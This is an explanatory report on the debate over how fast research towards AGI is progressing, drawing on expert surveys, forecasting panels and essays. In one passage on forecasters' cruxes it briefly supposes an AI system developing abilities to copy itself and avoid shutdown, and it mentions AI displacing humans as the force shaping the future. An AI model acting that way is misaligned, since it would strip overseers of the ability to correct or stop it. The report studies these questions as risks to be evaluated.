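# Steady Progress or New Science: Why AI Safety Researchers and Outside Observers Disagree About the Pace of Research Towards AGI

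## What the two sides claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies have made it their stated goal. Researchers disagree about how far away it is, and much of that disagreement is about what kind of research remains to be done. The steady-progress view is that ordinary advances, arriving about as often as they have in recent years, will add up to AGI. The new-science view is that AGI needs at least one advance different in kind from the recent ones, and that nobody can predict when it will come. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, lean towards the first view, while many academics and outside commentators lean towards the second.

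This report calls the two camps optimists and pessimists, referring only to their views on the speed of progress. Many optimists about speed fear that AGI would be a catastrophe, and a pessimist about speed can fear it just as much. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, expects AGI to come from a method nobody has yet found, but also thinks that colleagues who put the chance of disaster at 50% or less are far too hopeful (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025).

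### Language models and how they improve

The dispute centres on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers arranged in connected layers. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning. Most current language models use a network design from 2017 called the transformer. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers have the network predict the next word in enormous quantities of text and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors. They then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly and correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Rewarding correct solutions produces "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

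Models get better partly through scaling, which means using more computation ("compute") and data with largely unchanged methods, and partly through algorithmic progress, which means improving the methods so that a model can reach the same performance with less compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency has improved between twofold and sixfold a year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective resources behind a leading model grow between tenfold and thirtyfold a year.

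Confidence in scaling rests on "scaling laws", which are measured relationships between the compute and data used to train a model and how well it predicts text. These relationships have held while training compute grew by factors of a million to a billion, according to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). They are observations, with no mathematical guarantee that they will continue to hold. They can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast from that when a model will be able to do a particular job.

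The term "paradigm" causes more confusion than the others. It means a shared method that a field works within for years, but people disagree about how large a change must be to start a new one.

### Each view at its strongest

Careful optimists expect progress to come from more than making today's models bigger. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a May 2025 talk, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, dismisses the question of whether size alone is enough. Developers have kept changing the architecture, data and training since an early model from 2018, rather than only enlarging it. In her account, researchers at AI companies see a big part of their job as finding methods that improve results when scaled up. They believed they had several at an early stage, including training for reasoning and for long tasks that a model does by itself. She also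 argues that the progress of the past 10 to 15 years came from small and medium-sized improvements. She includes even the transformer among these, as a big improvement on the earlier networks used for language but not a change of paradigm.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski explains how such improvements can remove limits that look permanent. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT in 2022, raises that limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. Training on checkable problems, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, removes the need for a human judge on those problems. Demski counts two such changes of direction in four years and sees no reason for them to stop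 in the next four.

His argument depends on skills learned from checkable problems carrying over to work that computers can't check. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most evidence for reasoning training still came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about how far the gains would spread.

Optimists also have an answer to the possibility that language models will stop improving. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that no leading company has a reason to gamble on a different method while present ones keep producing gains, so the absence of a new paradigm is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find one. If the gains stopped, he argues, the companies would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and progress would then resume from where it had stopped. This assumes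 that one of those proposals would work, which pessimists doubt.

Pessimists hold that deep learning has limits that no amount of scaling will overcome. By Bengio's account, they argue that current systems rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, a grasp of cause and effect and an understanding of the physical world. Toner lists more practical unsolved problems. Models make up facts and are poor at assessing their own knowledge. They can often do an impressive task once but not reliably. They learn in one large batch during training and can keep track of some information during a conversation, but they have no good way to get better at a job over months, as an employee does.

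The new-science view is strongest when its proponents accept that models will keep improving at everything developers know how to measure and train. Their central claim is that a trend built from many past improvements is good evidence about further improvements of the same kind, but poor evidence about a different kind of discovery, since the data include no such discovery. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, stated the full position when he argued that human-level AI would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition and breakthroughs that nobody could foresee.

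The weak spot in the pessimists' argument is their account of what is missing. Unless they describe it precisely enough for others to check, they can dismiss any new success of existing methods as irrelevant. Toner said that several items on her own list might turn out to be tractable, though they had proved harder than some people expected.

### Four meanings of "something new"

Both camps agree that AGI needs something that does not exist yet. The phrase covers at least four different things:

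- a new technique within deep learning, comparable to training on human ratings or on checkable problems;
- a new architecture as important as the transformer, still trained by deep learning;
- a replacement for deep learning;
- a scientific theory of intelligence, from which engineers could work out a design.

Toner offers a way to place most of these views on one scale. She imagines the possible technologies as a tree that researchers are exploring, with current language models on one branch, and asks whether that branch is a good one. If it isn't, developers may have to go back a little way to a neighbouring branch, or a long way, perhaps to a point before deep learning.

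Astral Codex Ten dates the forks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, human-feedback training in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. As Alexander reads them, two of the best-known sceptics would return to the same fork but take different paths from it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models were the wrong turn and that AGI may still come from deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

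A theory of intelligence is not on this tree. Nobody derived language models from a theory of how minds work. As Toner notes, researchers often describe these systems as grown rather than built, because developers run an optimisation process over data and then test the result without understanding it part by part. Optimists can therefore point out that the field has come this far without such a theory, and pessimists can answer that the lack of one is why it will get stuck. Byrnes expects something between a replacement for deep learning and a theory. He thinks researchers will discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and that it will turn out to be fairly simple.

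The debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen shows how much depends on which meaning a speaker has in mind. Both say that the language models they were discussing perform poorly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. They also agree that a human with all of a model's knowledge could do much that the model cannot, and that existing techniques will have to change. Yet Demski, as Benson-Tilsen reports, puts the probability at around 50% that a general intelligence capable of rapid, unbounded self-improvement will exist by 2029, while Benson-Tilsen sees no good grounds for such confidence.

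They disagree about how deep the shortcomings go. Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, and that humans have few of them so far. Demski thinks adjustments within deep learning may be enough. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Entrants reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by modifying the transformer and repeating the data more often. This is some evidence for his view, but GPT-2 was a weak model, and learning language from less text falls short of having original ideas.

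Demski acknowledges that the shared facts only loosely constrain the date. His median estimate for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has been decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with people who expect it soon.

### Who holds which view

As this example suggests, the disagreement is not neatly between safety researchers and everyone else. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is an insider's impression, not a survey result, and he feels outnumbered. He adds that many of these people, if asked directly, readily agree that methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but then answer every other question about the future as though they will not. This helps explain why the two camps misunderstand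 each other.

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both work on AI safety and both expect that important ideas are missing. On the other side, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was extrapolating trends in computing towards human-level AI long before most of today's safety researchers entered the field. Researchers at the same organisation can also disagree. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both of the research group Epoch AI, gave different estimates of when AI would push American economic growth above 5% a year. Erdil's median was 30 to 35 years away or more, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

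Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. Toner avoids the term in the first post of her Substack newsletter because experts use it so differently. Byrnes applies it only to systems that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, reserves it for something that can affect the world in the way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out. Someone with a demanding definition can agree with an optimist about every system of the next ten years and still give a later date for AGI.

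### Whether, how many and how long

Arguments about timing often conflate whether AGI needs new ideas, how many it needs, and how long each takes to find. Even if AGI does need new ideas, its date depends largely on the other two answers. Suppose AGI requires *n* ideas that researchers must find one after another, each taking *w* years on average. The expected wait is then *n* × *w* years. Twenty modest ideas at six months each take ten years, the same as one large idea that takes ten years. If separate teams can look for the ideas at the same time, the wait shrinks towards the time needed to find the slowest one.

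Optimists usually have in mind many small ideas with a well-documented *w*, while pessimists have in mind either a few large ideas or a great many, with a *w* that nobody has been able to measure. Byrnes thinks AGI needs essentially one discovery, after which 0 to 30 person-years of further work might be enough. His rough guess is that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, which is sooner than some people who see no missing paradigm expect it. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning, and still gives it a one in four chance of arriving within three to five years.

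Commenters on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* discussed the same point. One wrote that if language models fall short, he sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Another replied that compute has only recently become cheap enough for the search. By his estimate, a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost around $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, so far more people could try unusual designs. Even so, he did not think such reasons alone justified putting the probability of a much better paradigm in the next ten years above roughly 25%.

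### What the international assessments conclude

The two *International AI Safety Reports* come closest to an official summary of expert opinion, because more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of the advisory panel. Neither edition takes a side. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming years, and that expert opinion and the available evidence supported each possibility. He described substantial disagreement over whether scaling, along with refining and combining existing techniques, could produce broadly human-level AI.

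The first edition is more definite about breakthroughs. It describes fundamental conceptual advances as too rare for forecasters to predict the next one by extending a trend. Statistical studies of past benchmark scores suggest that sudden large jumps are unlikely but don't rule them out. A breakthrough might also take time to have an effect, because some new methods show their advantage only at large scale, where experiments are expensive, and engineers have to fit them to existing chips and software. Bengio concluded that overcoming the present limits could take many years if it requires a major conceptual advance.

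The same edition opens with a late addition that supports the other side. After the writing finished in December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a reasoning model called o3, including a high score on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio says he had thought out of reach until recently.

The February 2026 edition presents four scenarios for 2030 developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible.

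| Progress to 2030 | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on human support | Returns from larger training runs fade, investment or other inputs run short, or no major algorithmic breakthrough comes | Speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
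| Slows | Useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills | Scaling and some new algorithms still help, but reasoning skills spread less than hoped | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Extensions of existing methods, or new algorithms, overcome weaknesses such as the inability to learn on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
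| Accelerates | Equal or superior to humans at cognitive tasks | Scaling continues within existing paradigms, with significant algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios do not line up with the two views. A lack of breakthroughs is one possible cause of a stall, and breakthroughs help drive the acceleration, although the OECD places that acceleration within existing paradigms. The historical comparison for it is DNA sequencing, which sped up because of new sequencing paradigms. Each historical case shows that a technology can follow a given path, but one case per path is not enough to show which path AI is on. Bengio and colleagues judged that developments during 2025 were largely consistent with rapid progress, but found little expert consensus about which trajectory was most likely.

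## What surveys show about who disagrees, and why

Several organisations now survey AI researchers, forecasters and the public about the future of AI, and some repeat their questions over time. Most ask when AI will reach some level of ability. A date alone does not show whether a respondent thinks AGI needs new ideas, because two people can name the same year for opposite reasons. Questions about methods address the dispute more directly, but they are less common and harder to word.

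### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of their field, along with a survey of the wider AI community (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Fortune (2025) compared the result with LeCun's view that larger language models will not reach human-level AI, and concluded that most academics in the field seemed to agree with him.

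The 76% figure is weaker evidence for the new-science view than it looks, because the question was about scaling up current approaches, which means making present methods bigger. Someone who expects AGI to come from a few more ordinary techniques, each comparable to training on checkable problems, could also answer "unlikely". Demski could therefore give that answer, and so could Byrnes and Marcus, who expect a larger change of method. The question separates people who think size alone is enough from everyone else, including most careful optimists.

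A respondent might also read "current approaches" to include AI companies' practice of steadily adding new techniques to improve their models. Someone who read it that way and still answered "unlikely" would hold something close to the new-science view. The percentage alone doesn't show how many people read the question each way.

Another question in the AAAI survey concerned symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing programs that manipulate explicit rules and logical statements. About 62% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning, and 25% put the share at three quarters or more. These respondents expect a large contribution from outside deep learning, but symbolic methods have existed since the 1950s, so combining them with neural networks does not obviously require new science. The panel listed as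 an open question whether human-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods.

The results also depend on who answered, because respondents chose which topics to give opinions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those summarised in the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer.

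*Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of nine people, illustrates a view that the AAAI question cannot capture. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new skills while in use, one of the abilities Toner listed as missing. Four of the six people who answered thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners, and five of seven gave less than even odds to such systems being widespread within three years. These people think something important is missing and expect engineers to supply it. The sample is too small to show how common this combination of views is, but anyone who holds it could truthfully answer with the 76% in the AAAI survey.

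### When researchers and forecasters expect AGI

The most detailed forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

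In the spring of 2026, the panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming the panel does reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

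Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts even odds in the late 2050s, although 2050 is easily misquoted as the date by which experts think AGI more likely than not. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date of 2047. This is surprising because they have a reputation for expecting slower progress than experts. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates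 of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts had.

The old difference persists on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts in late 2025, but experts tended to predict more progress where they differed. The investment writer Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes another survey, in which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues polled 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The superforecasters leaned towards slower progress than the AI specialists did, though all the groups' answers looked fairly similar.

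Differences within a group are often much larger than differences between groups, so knowing that somebody is an expert is little help in predicting which side of the dispute they are on. In 2025 LEAP's experts estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was 60%, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%. The most confident tenth gave at least 95%, and the least confident tenth gave no more than 10%.

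Panelists who give the same forecast can have different reasons for it. In explaining their late 2025 forecasts, some attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to bring in enough revenue to pay for it. In spring 2026 the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, a question that bears more directly on the dispute than any date. Its published highlights cover the dates but not the factors, so they don't show how many panelists think AGI depends on a breakthrough.

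The research group AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who publish AI research, with 738 respondents in 2022 and thousands in 2023. It asked them when machines, working without help, would outperform humans in every possible task, assuming that science continued without disruption. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that ChatGPT and other language models surprised these experts as much as everyone else.

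| Who answered | Year of survey | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Machines outperform humans in every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines outperform humans in every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2164 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
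| Experts (LEAP) | 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2047 |

### How much depends on the question

The two AI Impacts questions are the clearest evidence that wording matters. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 expected the automation of every occupation to become possible 69 years after machines could do every task better. This gap is far larger than the three years between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, even though it comes from one survey of one profession. Perhaps people picture a list of tests when they read "tasks", and doctors, judges and their own colleagues when they read "occupations". Comparing two groups that answered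 different questions therefore tells us little about how the groups differ.

Definitions create the same difficulty in public debate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, requires the performance of a top professional, and limits the cost. A system could meet Alexander's definition years before it met LEAP's. Some of the 16-year gap between 2034 and 2050 must come from the definitions, but nobody has asked the same people both questions to find out how much.

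An earlier LEAP question led to a public dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

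Critics pointed out that the institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. It had not asked how likely each scenario was. One objection, made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), was that the best match among three options may still be a poor match. For example, the rapid scenario might be the closest description even if AI fell well short of curing cancer.

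The blogger titotal raises the other objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which is that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects colleagues to read the evidence differently and split 20–60–20 between the three scenarios, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario while believing that it has no chance of happening. Another panelist, who sees a 20% chance of progress so rapid that everybody votes for it, would give the same answer, so averaging such answers does not produce the chance of rapid progress.

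The institute corrected its report. In the revised wording, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the 23% and 28% are the shares of panelists the average expert expects to choose each scenario.

The options offered may also have pushed the answers upwards. A commenter on titotal's post argued that even the slow scenario assumed more progress than the forecasting site Metaculus, an earlier survey of experts and an optimistic Wall Street analyst had predicted. Someone who expected AI to stall had no lower option to choose. As a warning, *A major flaw* also cites a survey that the institute published in 2023, in which a change of wording altered respondents' estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

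The 2026 AGI question shares part of the problem, since it is also about what panelists will say. But it is better designed, because a majority will either agree that AGI exists or not, so the 80% really is a probability. It is the probability of that agreement, though, and a cautious panel might not agree until some time after AGI arrives.

### Selection and expertise

Even with identical questions, some differences between groups would remain, and people's choice of career is one possible source. Those who already expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, or on its safety. AI Impacts examined this idea long before ChatGPT, using public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had collected. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people who made them into researchers working on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists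 and everyone else. For predictions made since 2000, the median dates for human-level AI were:

- 2031 for futurists;
- 2033 for AGI researchers;
- 2051 for other AI researchers;
- 2101 for everyone else.

These figures come from small samples. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others. The statements also come from people who chose to make predictions in public, and such people tend to name earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly. Still, the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers needs an explanation.

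Grace (2015) considers three possible explanations in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* AGI researchers might suffer from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Their expertise might let them see signs of progress before others do. Or they might have entered the field because they were already optimistic. She finds it hard to imagine that this selection effect plays no part.

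One set of predictions cannot separate these causes. If AI researchers' guesses are spread over a century and only the more hopeful half choose to work on AGI, the AGI researchers will name earlier dates than their colleagues without knowing anything more. They will also name earlier dates if everyone starts with the same guess and working on AGI reveals evidence that it is near. Grace hoped that the detailed spread of answers might help, since the planning fallacy should shorten everyone's predicted wait by the same fraction, while selection should leave only the early part of the range. She found that all three explanations predicted similar-looking graphs and roughly fitted the data.

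The futurists' predictions are weak evidence for selection, because the futurists had no obvious access to unpublished research yet expected human-level AI as early as the AGI researchers did. But there were only six futurists, and Grace suspected that her colleague had classed people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology.

Outsiders should move towards AGI researchers' dates if those researchers know more, but discount the dates if the field merely attracts optimists. AI Impacts reasoned that the effect of this selection could be no larger than the gap between groups, which was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. It also noted that selection should leave the people outside the field somewhat too pessimistic, but that most of the bias should be among those who enter it, because they are a much smaller group.

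The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to take a job preventing its dangers, so the near-consensus about language models that Byrnes perceives among safety researchers would be unsurprising even if the evidence were evenly balanced. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement would be in a randomly chosen group, though they may still be right.

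To tell selection from expertise, researchers would need to ask people for forecasts before and after they enter a field, or compare forecasts with what happened. On the second test, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that over the previous 18 months superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. That pattern fits expertise, but temperamentally optimistic people will also score well when progress is fast, so a single fast period cannot distinguish the two explanations.

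### Incentives and professional habits

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict AGI soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could come as early as 2026, and Fortune observed that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. In a survey Klement describes, AI experts expected AI to raise productivity and economic growth more than the other groups did. He suspects this is partly "talking your own book", an investor's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

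The LEAP results suggest that commercial interest explains only part of the disagreement. If it strongly shaped forecasts, the industry experts on the panel should expect much faster progress than the academics, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences among these groups, although prominent industry leaders were far more optimistic than the panel. Money may therefore help explain what chief executives say in public, but not why ordinary researchers disagree. An employee answering a research survey also has less to gain from optimism than an executive raising funds.

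Academics' professional habits push the other way. AAAI recounts how the field went through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Before the rise of deep learning, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". The community learned not to speculate about the future and left that to outsiders such as Bostrom. Academics who remember the winters have good reason to distrust confident predictions of when AGI will arrive, but the habit of not speculating could also make people slow to recognise a real change. AAAI adds that a good number of leading academics have recently broken this habit.

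Academics also have less direct experience of the newest systems, because universities cannot afford to develop the leading models. This could make them less informed, or less swayed by the enthusiasm inside AI companies. Neither effect would establish whether their objections are correct.

Some researchers also suspect the motives behind warnings of disaster. They believe that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to draw attention away from harms they are already causing. The AAAI panel replied that it is reasonable to question whether a company benefits from telling people that its technology will end humanity. A commercial motive also fits independent safety researchers poorly, since many of them expect AGI soon but have no product to sell.

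### Starting assumptions about unprecedented events

Some of the disagreement persists even when people share definitions and spend weeks exchanging arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose participants who disagreed about danger, so the results, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, are only indirect evidence about disagreement over the pace of research.

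The two groups made similar forecasts about speed. Asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 90% and the worried group 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

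Four centuries is a long gap between AI becoming better than people at nearly everything and AI taking over. Some sceptics argued that even a very capable AI would need strong physical abilities to take over, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg and colleagues listed the size of this gap as a question for further research. One reader of their summary objected that the question mixed ability with politics. For example, humans might hand decisions to AI advisers that faithfully served them, and it was unclear whether that would count as displacement.

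Discussion changed participants' estimates of the probability of catastrophe only a little. The median fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The estimates moved so little even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

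The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the median gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, meaning that participants did not expect it to bring the groups much closer on risk.

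Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the effect of humans on less intelligent species, many of which died out after people arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics tended to want a demonstration. Both starting points have precedents. A forecaster who has learned that dramatic predictions usually fail will demand a lot of evidence for the next one, while one who thinks AI resembles the arrival of a new species will consider the history of technology a poor guide.

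These assumptions may explain why two well-informed people weigh the same trend differently. People may also pick up the assumptions from their peers. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects sensible trust, since a change of mind among respected colleagues would suggest new information. Relying on peers also means that a community can stay confident partly because its members see one another staying confident.

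A pilot survey from 2025 tested disagreement about the pace of progress more directly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that progress would suddenly accelerate before 2029, with some two-year period bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR measured progress by "effective compute", the combined growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency.

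The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap closed. Assuming better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks made little difference, partly because many participants already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. On this narrow question, the superforecasters seem to have been skeptical mainly about whether AI would become a capable researcher, and less about how that would affect the pace of progress.

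Other conditions left the groups further apart. When participants assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed strongly about how an acceleration would affect society. The experts generally thought it implied AGI, but the superforecasters were split. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was very small and individual answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

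## Arguments that general intelligence needs a theory nobody has

Some people who expect a long wait for AGI argue that building a general intelligence requires understanding something nobody yet understands. Versions of this argument are older than today's language models. Their proponents disagree about what is missing. It might be a science of the brain, a philosophical account of creativity, a learning algorithm or a whole collection of ideas, so a reply that refutes one version may not refute the others.

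### A science of cognition

In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass human intelligence and then improve faster than people could follow. They argued that faster hardware only runs existing programs faster, and that a human-level machine needs far more capable software, which nobody can write without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

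Their second premise is the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". The third premise is that insights come irregularly. Major breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them, and a new paradigm sometimes makes scientists reopen questions they thought they had settled. Kurzweil's date would require brain science to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves saw no reason to expect that.

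If nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, as the third premise holds, nobody can be sure that it is far away. Yet Allen and Greaves concluded that the singularity would be "a very long time coming", so their conclusion must rest mainly on the complexity brake. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the essay into numbered steps and finds too little evidence in it to judge whether progress is too slow. To judge whether a slow field with far to go will reach its goal by 2045, researchers would need comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

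In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technology writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That successor could design one only 2^(1/4) times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 19%. Multiplying √2 × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) and so on gives a total that approaches 2, so all the later designs together would at most double the first AI's intelligence. But the square is an assumption, and the calculation starts with an AI that already outperforms its makers, so it applies to progress after AGI and gives no reason to expect AGI itself to come late.

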